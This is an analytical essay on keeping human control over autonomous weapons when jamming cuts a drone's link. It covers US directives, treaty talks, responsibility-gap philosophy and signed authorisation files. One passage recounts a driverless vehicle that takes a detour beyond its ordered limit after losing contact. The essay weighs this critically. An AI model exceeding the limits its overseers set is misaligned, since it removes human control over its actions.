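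The loophole matters less if senior review is strict, but outsiders can't tell whether it is. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson quoted by Human Rights Watch said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Perhaps no one had proposed a weapon that needed it, or perhaps offices had classified their weapons to avoid it. When civil society groups asked again in January 2023, an official declined to comment on individual weapons.

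### What replaced the rule in 2023

The Department of Defense left the lost-link sentence out of the 2023 directive entirely. Instead, it exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no modes "in which they are intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". A drone programmed to search for new targets when its link fails has such a mode and needs senior review, so most of the old rule still applies indirectly.

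That may be why its disappearance drew little comment. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive, goes through the new text paragraph by paragraph in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. He welcomes the new wording as a clarification that any weapon with an autonomous mode needs review, but doesn't mention the sentence it replaced. He says he flags only the most significant changes, so he may have thought the old sentence redundant. Human Rights Watch criticises the new directive for deleting several references to "control", but doesn't mention the lost-link rule either.

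The old sentence still added something, because the new test depends on what people intend the weapon to do. Suppose jamming cuts the link to a semi-autonomous drone and its tracking software slips from the military truck to a civilian one beside it. Nobody intended that, so under the new test the drone has no autonomous mode. The 2012 rule still required the designers to prevent the slip, whereas the 2023 text treats it as a failure, whose probability and consequences they must minimise. According to the glossary, minimising means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The new wording is more realistic, because engineers could never have guaranteed that a tracker wouldn't slip. But it turns a flat requirement into a judgement about how much risk to accept, and people who want the weapon will have a say in it.

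A second change has received even less attention in this context but probably matters more. The 2012 directive exempted some defensive weapons from senior review, such as guns that shoot down incoming missiles while a person supervises. The exemption applied only to the defence of crewed bases and vehicles, where, as Scharre explains, people were close enough to shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The 2023 version drops that condition. It exempts networked defences located away from the people they protect, and supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

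If jamming cuts the link between a gun on an uncrewed boat and its supervisor on shore, the gun may go on choosing targets with nobody aboard to switch it off. The boat's makers would not have needed senior approval, because the gun is designed to have a supervisor. This exemption covers only attacks on equipment, but such attacks can still kill people. While a gun that shoots at incoming drones is unlikely to kill a civilian, one that shoots at approaching boats might kill a fisherman.

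| What the weapon does after its link fails | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| A semi-autonomous drone flies on to the truck its operator selected | No senior review | No senior review |
| A semi-autonomous drone has a fallback of searching for new targets | Breaks the lost-link rule, so the design needs senior review | Has an autonomous mode, so the design needs senior review |
| An autonomous drone keeps searching | Within policy after senior review, until its time runs out | Within policy after senior review, inside its limits of time and area |
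| A supervised gun on an uncrewed boat keeps firing at incoming drones | Needs senior review | No senior review |

The directive excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand, and gives wire-guided ones as an example, so it seems not to cover a single-use drone that a pilot steers through a fibre-optic cable until impact. If the manufacturer adds software that finishes the attack when the fibre snaps, the drone is no longer purely hand-guided and the directive probably covers it.

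### What the 2023 text does require

The most useful requirement for a drone without a link is that testing and training must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. The area limit is new, and Scharre takes the provision to mean that the department cannot field autonomous weapons without limits on time and area.

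Losing the link does not by itself require the weapon to stop, but it must stop when it reaches a limit because it can no longer get operator input. The strike in the imagined mission fell within both limits, so the drone complied with this part of the policy. If it had still been searching at the end of the hour, it should have stopped. The Department of Defense does not specify how a drone should do this, but it could presumably land, fly home or destroy itself.

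Commanders may be able to make the rule stricter. The directive also requires weapons to stay within "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" that match the commander's intentions. A commander who approves an hour's search only because someone will be watching could state that the search must end if the link fails. This would work only if the commander thought to give that instruction and the drone could follow it.

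Human Rights Watch and Scharre both consider "sufficient confidence" weaker than the old text, which required the same measures to "ensure" the result. The guidelines for senior review are firmer, requiring the three officials to verify before formal development that the design meets the limits of time and area.

Jamming may also trigger a new review. A modified version of an approved autonomous weapon needs another review if its makers expect enemy countermeasures substantially different from those in the original approval. A drone approved for use against an enemy with few jammers would need a second review if its makers adapted it for a front like Ukraine's. It is less clear whether an unmodified drone sent to the same front would need one. The military services must monitor changes in the operational environment that call for more testing, but such testing is not the same as a new decision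 by senior officials.

The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires that relevant personnel be able to audit technology and data sources. It also incorporates the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, including one called "traceable". This principle requires that personnel understand the technology and how it was developed, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. It does not require that investigators be able to trace an attack to the people behind it. Meeting the principle would help an inquiry find out why the software mistakes water tanks for rocket launchers, but would not provide a record of the last ten minutes of the drone's flight.

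The 2012 version of the directive required weapons to give operators "traceable feedback on system status", which the 2023 version changed to "transparent feedback". "Traceable" could be read as implying a record that someone could follow afterwards, while "transparent" concerns what the operator can see at the time. Neither version requires a recorder that would survive the weapon's destruction. Test officials set standards for collecting data after a weapon enters service, and those could cover flight logs, but the directive doesn't specify what to collect.

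The "governable" principle requires the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. An operator who has lost the link can't deactivate the weapon. The software on board might detect some faults and shut itself down, but it won't detect a fault when it misclassifies a farmer's truck as a military one with high confidence. The guidelines for fielding also require that developers be able to reprogram a weapon quickly when they discover unintended behaviour, but this protects people only from later flights.

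The directive binds the Department of Defense but not the CIA, which Human Rights Watch notes has played an active role in the use of armed drones. The 2023 version also keeps the 2012 waiver for urgent military need but loosens it slightly. Any one of the approving officials can now ask for the waiver, whereas the old wording suggested that they had to ask together. The new waiver also omits the 2012 exception that expressly kept the legal review in place, although another paragraph still requires legal reviews of all these weapons.

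### Washington's changes in 2026

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved its revised targeting doctrine, which includes the expected move towards AI that acts under human monitoring. It did not announce the change and has not published the document, which is unclassified, so the public knows it mainly through the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. In a chapter about the future, the doctrine also suggests that the speed of warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", but a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

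If people only monitor the system, it can still act after jamming has cut them off, as any supervised weapon can. Bloomberg's account of the doctrine mentions no rule for that situation. The doctrine makes commanders responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" of operations in their area and for obeying the law of war, whatever automated tools they use. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but doesn't provide them.

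President Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum on AI in national security, on 5 June. Its 90-day deadline for updating Directive 3000.09 fell on 3 September. The White House wants the new version to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", and requires an annual review.

The memorandum doesn't mention lost communications, but it requires national security agencies to make sure that the AI they adopt is controllable. The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A drone searching for targets while its communications are jammed does not meet that definition, at least until it regains contact. A Pentagon lawyer might answer that the definition applies to the system as a whole, and that grounding the drones after a bad strike counts as corrective action. The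 updated directive would be a good place to settle which reading applies.

Agencies must also ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system on which troops depend, or disable or degrade it. The drafters probably had software suppliers and hackers in mind, but jamming can also prevent a weapon's use. Taken literally, this requirement favours drones that keep attacking without a link, which conflicts with the controllability requirement.

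The memorandum's section on accountability is also narrow. *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a White House fact sheet, promises clear lines of accountability, but under this section commanders and agency heads remain "responsible and accountable" for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and Americans' civil liberties. Commanders are still answerable for attacks under other rules, but the section does not add to those rules. The memorandum also creates no rights enforceable against the United States, so the farmer's family could not rely on it in court.

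Commentators disagree about the memorandum's general direction. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees it and an executive order from the same week as a turn towards caution. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* describes the memorandum as an instruction to speed up adoption and revoke some of the previous administration's restrictions. The text supports both descriptions, so it is a poor guide to what the Pentagon will decide about lost links.

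It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline. Its later announcements were about organisation. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer, to build and provide autonomous and robotic capabilities across the armed forces (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the planners want the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The article, published on 2 December, covers deadlines for career fields, legislation and the choice of a commander, but doesn't mention a new version of Directive 3000.09.

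The new command could change who is accountable. The services now generally supply the weapons, and other commanders use them. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities", so one headquarters might both supply the drones and direct some of their use. The US special operations command already does both, so the arrangement can work. But the headquarters that chose the fallback setting would also have to judge whether that setting was safe, unless the Pentagon gave that job to someone else.

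### Britain, China and a voluntary declaration

The United Kingdom has relied on broader principles. Its defence ministry said in 2022 that it opposed AI-enabled weapons without meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement, and its 2024 rules on dependable AI, known as JSP 936, built on that policy. The ministry's principles require clear human responsibility for AI systems and defined means of human control throughout a system's life. A person who sets the limits before launch could satisfy these principles in some contexts and not in others. Whether that would be enough for a drone over farmland depends largely on who decides what the context requires.

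British officials were considering lifting requirements that humans always choose targets, Semafor reported in June 2026, citing the Financial Times. One official argued that adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop". Such requirements also limit what a drone may do when it loses its communications link. It may finish attacking a target its operator picked, but it may not find another by itself, however its makers classify it. If Britain lifts the requirements, it will need to decide separately what a drone does when its link fails, or leave that decision to manufacturers. Ukraine's reported ban on full autonomy in the final stage of an attack has a similar effect, although its forces are apparently testing how far they can depart from it.

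In papers for the UN expert group, China has called autonomous weapons unacceptable only if they meet several conditions together. One is that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started, which a jammed drone might meet. The weapon must also operate without human control throughout its task, have indiscriminate effects and evolve beyond human expectations. Few real weapons would meet all these conditions. The drone in the imagined mission would not, because it had an operator for twenty minutes and its software did not change in flight.

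In 2023, the United States launched a voluntary political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which dozens of states have since endorsed. It calls for military AI to operate within a responsible human chain of command and control and to have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The language closely follows the Pentagon's "governable" principle and has the same weakness when nobody can reach the weapon. A state could endorse the declaration and still field drones that search for targets after losing their link.

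### Two years to draft an instrument

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The expert group that agreed the principles on human responsibility meets under this convention. In 2023, it reported that states should, where necessary, limit the types of target these weapons can attack and how long, where and at what scale they operate. These limits resemble those in the 2023 US directive, and they can work when communications fail because people set them beforehand.

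On 21 November 2026, after a five-day conference in Geneva, the convention's members gave the expert group a new two-year mandate. According to A News, the group is to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The members did not agree to negotiate a treaty, and they postponed deciding whether the instrument will be binding.

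Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and argued that a binding instrument was still possible. She acknowledged that the outcome fell short of the UN secretary-general's goal of concluding one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, pointing out that in a General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

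That majority can't adopt a protocol on its own, because the convention works by consensus, which in practice lets a single state block a decision. Russia has argued for years that existing law is sufficient. According to Human Rights Watch in 2023, the United States opposed negotiating new law and preferred voluntary commitments. Its 2021 proposal for a code of conduct won little support. Treaty supporters therefore have to choose between a text that the major military powers might accept and a stronger one agreed elsewhere, probably without those powers.

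A lost-link clause might be easier to agree on than a general ban, since even the Pentagon once had one. An older precedent is the 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines, which forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. It also requires anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they break loose.

The 1907 rule would not have saved the farmer, because the drone struck ten minutes after the jamming began. Drones move and search, so their time limit would need to be much shorter than a mine's, perhaps a minute or two, or zero in places with many civilians. States would also find it hard to check each other's compliance. Inspectors could examine the mechanism in a captured mine, but a drone's response to lost communications is a software setting that its owner can change quickly.

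Lost links are a harder problem for the broader treaty proposals. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic want to prohibit weapons that by their nature select and attack targets without meaningful human control, and to regulate other autonomous weapons so that nobody can use them without it. The drone in the imagined mission was arguably under meaningful human control for twenty minutes. If a treaty requires control until impact, every such drone must stop attacking when its link fails, so an enemy could stop an attack by jamming the link. Depending on how the treaty defines autonomous weapons, this requirement might also prohibit fire-and-forget missiles, which many armies have used for decades.

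If control at launch is enough, the treaty has to specify how much the person launching the weapon must know and how tightly they must limit it. Otherwise, a commander could let the weapon operate across a whole district for six hours and claim to have exercised control. The ICRC's 2021 recommendations called for both limits on targets, time, area and scale, and human supervision with timely intervention and deactivation. Drafters who adopt both will still have to decide whether the limits are enough when supervision fails.

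## Can a person answer for a decision made entirely before launch?

If limits on time, area and targets replace a supervisor, the people who set them must answer for an attack they never saw. A commander can usually answer for a flight that nobody could stop, if the commander understood what the drone would do on its own and was free not to launch it. Some philosophers argue that when a machine selects the targets, nobody has enough control over the deaths to deserve blame for them. That conclusion is too strong for the drone in the imagined mission, though armies may find it harder than it sounds to ensure that commanders have that understanding and freedom.

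### The argument that nobody is responsible

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned a similar idea into a case against autonomous weapons. Put together, their argument has five steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could foresee it.
2. A machine that selects its own targets takes control and foresight away from the people who built it, ordered its use and launched it.
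3. The machine cannot be responsible in their place.
4. Nobody, therefore, is responsible for the people it kills.
5. It is wrong to fight with a weapon whose killings nobody can answer for.

Matthias thinks the maker of an ordinary machine transfers control to the user through the operating manual, which describes how the machine should behave. If a man burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because candles aren't supposed to explode. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory disrupts this arrangement, because its maker can't predict what it will learn and so can't describe its behavior in a manual.

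Sparrow imagines an aircraft, run by an advanced AI, that deliberately and for reasons of its own bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The programmers may have warned the army that this could happen, and in any case they can't control a machine that learns from experience, any more than parents can control their grown children. The commander sent the aircraft but didn't choose the target. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. The army must either leave the deaths unanswered or punish an officer for something the officer didn't control.

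The fifth step is Sparrow's own. He thinks the least we owe our enemies is for someone to accept responsibility for killing them, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who that person is and what the reasons were. The farmer's family would probably ask for the same things.

### Testing the argument on a jammed drone

In Matthias's first example, a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover by radio, with signals that take twenty minutes to arrive, and the rover falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the loss. That seems right if the technician took every sensible precaution, but not if a colleague had pointed out the hole on a map and the technician had driven on anyway. Whoever planned the drive knew about the delay and could allow for it. A commander who expects jamming can also plan for it, and so is excused, morally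 as well as legally, for failing to recall the weapon but not for the plan itself.

Similarly, a person can foresee a risk and answer for it without knowing which case will go wrong. Matthias argues in a footnote that even if 97% of lifts run close to their best, that is no guarantee against errors, so he thinks the figure doesn't help to settle who is responsible. But a doctor may know that a drug harms one patient in ten thousand without knowing which one. She can still explain why she prescribed it, and she deserves blame if she ignored a warning on the packet. In the same way, a commander who knows how often the software mistakes farm trucks for military ones can answer for the risk. If nobody tested the software near farms, the commander has no figure to rely on and should have asked for one.

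The second step depends on the machine. Matthias mainly blames learning during operation, but the drone's software doesn't change in flight. His argument that some machines act where their makers can't observe them, so the makers may discover a fault only much later, fits the drone better. One of his examples is missile targeting systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises his view as a sliding scale, on which people are less responsible the less they can control or intervene in what the technology does. Taken literally, this would let an army reduce its officers' responsibility by giving them worse radios. Jamming takes away the operator's control over the last ten minutes, but not the control the commander had earlier over the area, the hour, the type of target and whether to fly at all.

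Sparrow's aircraft also has something like beliefs and desires and understands that the soldiers are surrendering, while the drone only compares images with patterns. Sparrow accepted in 2007 that the autonomous weapons then in service were more like long-range artillery, which may go astray but leaves the officer who orders the firing responsible. The drone is much closer to artillery than to his aircraft, even though its commander chooses an area rather than an aiming point.

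Few people would disagree with Sparrow's third step when it is applied to today's machines. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control and too young to be fully responsible, and concludes that it is hard to say who answers for what they do. Yet most people would blame the adult who armed the child, and blame that adult more because the child was hard to control. The Rome Statute makes it a war crime to enlist children under fifteen or use them in fighting, whatever the children go on to do. The law can therefore condemn a decision to send a fighter whom nobody will be able to control.

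This still leaves deaths that no careful person could have foreseen. Sparrow allows for accidents in war and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody answerable. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do, which they call "blank check" responsibility. The idea has much the same appeal as naming one commander to answer for each flight. But accepting responsibility for a mistake isn't the same as having made it. A minister who resigns over a subordinate's error may be behaving honourably, but the inquiry still has to find out what the subordinate did. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a chapter published by Cambridge University Press, argues that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a responsibility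 gap and that such a gap isn't necessarily a problem.

Sparrow later gave more weight to the other side, and *Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016) sets out to make part of the ethical case for autonomous targeting. But his earlier paper's prediction that armies would drop human oversight, partly because an enemy could attack the communications it depends on, has held up well. Jamming in Ukraine has pushed both sides in that direction.

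### Which part of human control does jamming break?

Diplomats and campaigners usually discuss these questions under the heading of meaningful human control, the disputed standard that people must have enough influence over an attack to answer for it. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a definition that doesn't require anyone to be holding the controls. It has two conditions:

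- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** what the system does leads back to at least one person, somewhere in its design or use, who understands what it can do and also understands that others may justly hold them to account for it.

Jamming damages tracking almost at once. The commander's reason for the attack was to destroy enemy vehicles, and the enemy leaving or surrendering would have been an obvious reason to stop. While the link worked, the drone and its operator could together respond to all of these reasons, because someone could tell the operator that the column had gone. After the jamming, the drone could respond only to reasons that its developers had turned into software. It could react to the shape of a vehicle, but not to news from the scouts, or to a driver waving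 a white cloth unless somebody had trained it to recognise one.

How much a lost link matters depends on the drone's fallback behaviour. If the commander wanted attacks only under supervision, a drone that flies home when its link fails still tracks that reason. A working link doesn't guarantee tracking, since the operator may be too busy or too badly briefed to notice the reasons to stop.

Jamming doesn't affect tracing, because what the commander understood about the drone at launch doesn't change when the radio fails. But tracing can fail well before then if the developers know about the drone's trouble with farm trucks, the commander knows about the farms, and neither tells the other. There may then be nobody in the chain who understands what this drone is likely to do in this place, even with a perfect radio link. Tracing in this sense requires only that such a person exists, though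 whether an inquiry can find them depends on the records.

Other definitions are stricter. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier surveys to list four elements that most definitions share: trained and informed operators, an effective way to intervene, a predictable and well-tested system, and an accountability framework covering the weapon's whole life. By that standard, meaningful control of the drone ended when the jamming began. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote Directive 3000.09, says the United States has consistently opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" because it implies more supervision than many existing precision weapons receive. According to Hepworth and colleagues, the UN expert group now prefers "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The new wording allows for judgement before launch, but states can still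 disagree about what suits the context.

### Orders for people who are out of reach

Commanders were losing contact with their troops long before drones existed. One answer was mission command, which Hepworth and colleagues trace to the Prussian army of about 150 years ago. The commander explains the purpose of a mission, the result it should achieve and the risks worth taking, and leaves subordinates to decide how to do it. NATO has adopted mission command as its command philosophy. Suppose a lieutenant is ordered to hold a hill to stop the enemy from crossing a nearby bridge. The radio fails, and the lieutenant sees the enemy heading for a different crossing. Under mission command, the lieutenant should move the platoon, because holding the hill was only a means of stopping the enemy from crossing.

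This shows that people can answer for orders whose results they won't see, and armies have relied on it for generations. But it is a weaker precedent for the drone, because the commander answers for the order and the lieutenant answers for what the platoon does after the radio fails. A drone can't answer for what it does, so either the commander answers for that too or no one does.

Horowitz takes the more confident view that human judgement doesn't require continuous oversight. He imagines an air-to-air missile that uses AI to find its target where communications don't work. A commander has authorised the use of force, an operator launches the missile, and nobody can overrule it afterwards. He sees no less accountability here than with today's radar-guided missiles, which also have to find their targets. He thinks the commander who authorised the mission would still be accountable if an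 uncrewed aircraft had permission to attack enemy bombers. But he thinks an autonomous tank would probably need a lot of human oversight, given the variety of things it might meet on the ground. His rule of thumb is that the "cleaner" the battlefield is, the easier it is to accept autonomy.

The missile example is persuasive because the missile's flight is short and it encounters few civilian vehicles. Neither is true of a drone that searches farmland for ten minutes. By Horowitz's rule, the drone is closer to the tank than to the missile, so his argument supports some decisions made entirely before launch and counts against others.

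### A directive written in advance

A commander with an hour to plan an attack can't study everything the drone might do. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes doing most of that thinking earlier, by writing an advance control directive that would set out what a machine may do while nobody can reach it. She adapts the idea from medicine, where patients can write an advance care directive saying which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves.

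She suggests nine kinds of content and leaves the details to each state. The right-hand column below shows what they might look like for the imagined mission.

| Contents that Devitt suggests | A possible entry for the drone |
|---|---|
| Description of the machine, including its weaknesses | Sometimes confuses farm trucks with military ones; loses its link near jammers |
| Conditions in which it works | Daylight, dry weather, open ground with little civilian traffic |
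| Missions it may carry out, with their limits | Attacks on military vehicles in a marked area, and what to do if the link fails |
| Legal and other rules | Rules of engagement and the findings of the weapon review |
| The commander's goals and attitude to risk | Losing the drone is better than hitting a civilian vehicle |
| Who is responsible for what | The manufacturer for how the software works, the commander for the area, time and fallback |
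| Safety procedures | How to arm and disarm the drone, and when to ground it |
| Damage and recovery | Who collects an unexploded drone from a field |
| Records | What the drone stores for a later review |

A team would prepare the directive over many sessions. Devitt proposes a team including the commander, legal advisers, technical and operational experts, simulation specialists and decision scientists. Commanding officers would sign the directive before the operation, and they would need to know the machine intimately. More senior leaders would get a summary of the directive's main decision points, yet Devitt suggests as a general rule that the higher commander should accept ultimate responsibility for the deployment. This is hard to reconcile with the tracing condition, because someone who has read only a summary may not understand the machine well enough to answer for it.

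Simulation matters most for link loss. Devitt points to a wargaming method that lets analysts make sensors inaccurate, delay or corrupt messages, and change how often a radio tries to resend them. Planners could use something similar to simulate the imagined mission hundreds of times, cutting the link at a different minute each time, and show the commander every vehicle the drone would have hit. Devitt also suggests slowing down simulations of very fast systems and speeding up simulations of very slow ones, so people can follow the machine's decisions. All this is still a proposal, and she says the wargaming software needs more development before anyone can verify it. She presents it only as an example of the kinds of tools that might help.

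The directive has two limits. First, Devitt claims only that if using an autonomous weapon is justified in a particular case, there should be a directive that explains why. Writing one doesn't make the attack justified. Second, although she presents the directive as a form of command, its style is almost the opposite of mission command. Mission orders include little detail about how to do things, while a directive would list many options and the conditions for each. A machine needs that detail because it can't be trusted with a loose order, but detailed orders have sometimes failed soldiers. Devitt herself mentions the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British.

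### A robot that exceeded its orders

Hepworth and colleagues prefer to stay closer to mission command. They want machines to act within a commander's intent, and they think most of the principles carry over. The analyst Robert Bunker had earlier concluded that mutual trust with a machine was impossible and that shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative applied only in part. Hepworth and colleagues agree about trust but think the other four do apply, though a machine's understanding is functional and its initiative has bounds.

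They support this mainly with a story. A commander under fire needs to get an unconscious soldier to surgery, and enemy air defences have ruled out a helicopter. An unarmed driverless vehicle offers three routes. The commander chooses the partly hidden one, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and orders it to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the news when the vehicle is partway round, and approves.

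Most people would want the ambulance to keep going. The commander had made it clear that saving the soldier came first, and the soldier might have died waiting for an answer. But a limit that a machine may exceed whenever it can't get a reply offers little protection if the machine carries explosives. The commander's intent could also be used to justify a drone searching a little way beyond the marked area after finding nothing inside it. Later approval can make a detour acceptable, because the vehicle can still turn round, but a commander can't authorise a strike after it has happened.

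Before leaving, the vehicle in the story repeats the mission back to the commander, with its route and main constraints. Armies call this a back brief, and it would be worth copying. If the drone's control station had displayed "if link fails, keep searching" and waited for the operator to accept it, it would be hard for anyone to claim later that they hadn't known.

Hepworth and colleagues also deny that an accountability gap exists, since a series of human decisions always leads up to a weapon's deployment. That is true, but those decisions can still leave each person with only a small part of the blame. Hepworth and colleagues would hold the whole military unit accountable, using controls that armies already have. At Kunduz, fault was spread across several teams, and the victims found the result unsatisfying.

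### What a soldier can do that a drone cannot

A soldier who loses contact can consider what the commander would have wanted, and can refuse to fire. Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, argues this from experience in *We Shot the Wrong People*. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight in the Afghan mountains, radio intercepts and reports from his snipers and machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. He authorised his men to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

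Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but not in close combat on the ground. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers use context and behaviour to tell the difference. Software compares pixels with learned patterns, which Ramos considers computation rather than judgment.

One reply is that Ramos's own story shows judgement failing under good conditions, with working radios, air support and elite troops. Ramos admits this, and says that AI that flagged contradictions in the reports might have helped him. A better reply is that he could answer for a shot he didn't fire, even though he relied on information from others. The drone's commander is in much the same position, but without a Ranger at the other end who might look through the scope and hold fire. A directive can't replace that Ranger's judgement,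 so it should keep the drone away from tasks that need it, such as deciding whether a man unloading a truck is a soldier or a farmer. A commander who gives a drone such a task should expect to answer for the result.

### Approvals that go stale or become routine

Circumstances can change after the commander signs. In the imagined mission, the enemy left and a farmer arrived within half an hour. Shorter limits reduce this problem, but experience in medicine suggests that planning ahead can still fail. Devitt reports extensive evidence that advance care directives don't produce the outcomes that matter, partly because a patient's condition changes quickly and real situations are more complicated than expected. She replies that a machine, unlike a person, can be confined to a few functions and won't change its mind about the agreement.

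This is only a partial answer, because a machine that never departs from its instructions will also follow them when they no longer make sense. The medical comparison has two other weaknesses. Doctors and relatives at the bedside interpret a patient's directive, but nobody can interpret the commander's directive for a drone that has lost its link. Patients also make decisions about their own bodies, whereas the commander's directive puts other people at risk, including the farmer, who never agreed to it. The comparison does support the narrower point that a decision made in advance can be valid if the person making it was well informed.

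Signing could also become a formality. Devitt expects the first directive for a weapon to be laborious and later ones to draw on a library of earlier documents. This saves work, but it is also how people come to sign things they haven't read. If the drone is flying over farmland on a directive copied from a desert exercise, the signature is very weak evidence that the commander considered the actual mission. Devitt recognises the same danger in medicine, where ticking boxes can replace serious thought and a directive carries less weight if it rests on a single conversation. She proposes judging the process as well as the signature. If officials gave the commander only part of the relevant information, the commander didn't truly decide. An inquiry could check this fairly easily by asking what the commander saw in the simulations, what questions they raised, and whether the directive changed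 as a result.

### The moral crumple zone

A signed directive makes it easy to find somebody to blame, which is itself a danger. In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the nearest human in a complex automated system can end up taking the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. She called this the moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

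Walker-Munro and Assaad (2022), in *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind*, argue that a human in the loop is "no safeguard against failure". In 1981, a hydraulic robot arm killed Kenji Urada, who was doing maintenance on it while it was still switched on. Urada was blamed for breaking the safety rules. Perhaps he had broken them, but that doesn't settle whether anyone should have designed an arm that could move with a person beside it. They also imagine a pilot who attacks a convoy of refugees because sensor drones have identified it as military. The pilot made the last decision and would be the obvious person to blame, though the error began in the drones.

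In 2019, the psychologist Bertram Malle and two co-authors published three survey studies on how people assign blame for a decision about a missile strike on a terrorist compound. Launching the strike would put a child's life at risk, and cancelling it would risk a terrorist attack. Participants read that the choice fell to a human drone pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone. Of those asked, 72% were comfortable making moral judgements about the AI and 51% about the drone. Among these participants, more than 80% thought the strike should go ahead, whoever or whatever decided. But they blamed the pilot and the machines differently depending on whether each launched or cancelled the strike, apparently because they made different assumptions about where each stood in the chain of command.

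In a 2020 study closer to Elish's concern, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car with both a human and an automated driver killed a pedestrian. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both made errors, participants blamed the machine less than the human. This fits Elish's account, but neither study tested a machine that its supervisor could no longer reach. People might well blame an operator less if the screen had gone dead. The blame could then move up to the commander who signed the directive, but no higher.

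Devitt answers with the part of the directive that says who is responsible for what. It separates functions that the manufacturer designed from behaviour that the commander authorised, so an inquiry would have a reason to question both. She also considers spreading responsibility across the whole planning team, and notes that Australia was considering laws to make the company liable when a self-driving car's software causes a crash. She rejects company liability for war because she thinks specific people must be responsible for acts of force. A team can share responsibility and still meet that requirement if everyone signs for their own part. The developers could sign for the test results, the reviewers for the conditions they approved, and the commander for sending this drone to this place.

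Holding a commander responsible for a decision made before launch would be unfair if the commander had no real choice. Devitt argues that commanders can't be morally responsible for decisions that others pressured or manipulated them into. She calls such a soldier a "cooked apple", meaning someone sane and well-meaning whose small role in a complicated system has taken away the awareness and freedom that responsibility requires. Commanders must therefore be able to refuse to sign, for example because the drone performs badly near farms, without losing their posts. If everyone knows that refusing ends a career, the signature mainly protects the people who demanded it from blame.

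## How can a weapon's authority be limited when no one can reach it?

A commander's signed directive can limit a drone that is out of contact only if the drone carries the limits in a form its computer can check. Digital signatures, clocks and position sensors make this possible for limits on time, area and number of attacks. They are much less useful for determining whether a truck belongs to a soldier or a farmer.

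### What a signed authorisation contains

An authorisation for the imagined mission could be a short file with seven entries.

| Field | Entry for the imagined mission | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The commander, identified by a key number | Approval by someone without the power to give it |
| Weapon | This drone's serial number and software version | Reuse on another drone, or on software nobody reviewed |
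| Target class | Military vehicles | Attacks on buildings or people on foot |
| Area | A square 2 km on each side, given by coordinates | A search that drifts into the next village |
| Start and end | 14:00 to 15:00 | An attack on yesterday's information |
| Number of attacks | One | A second strike on the same approval |
| Fallback behaviour | Search until the end time, then fly home | A default setting that the commander never saw |

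Because the fallback is in the file, the commander has to approve it along with the target.

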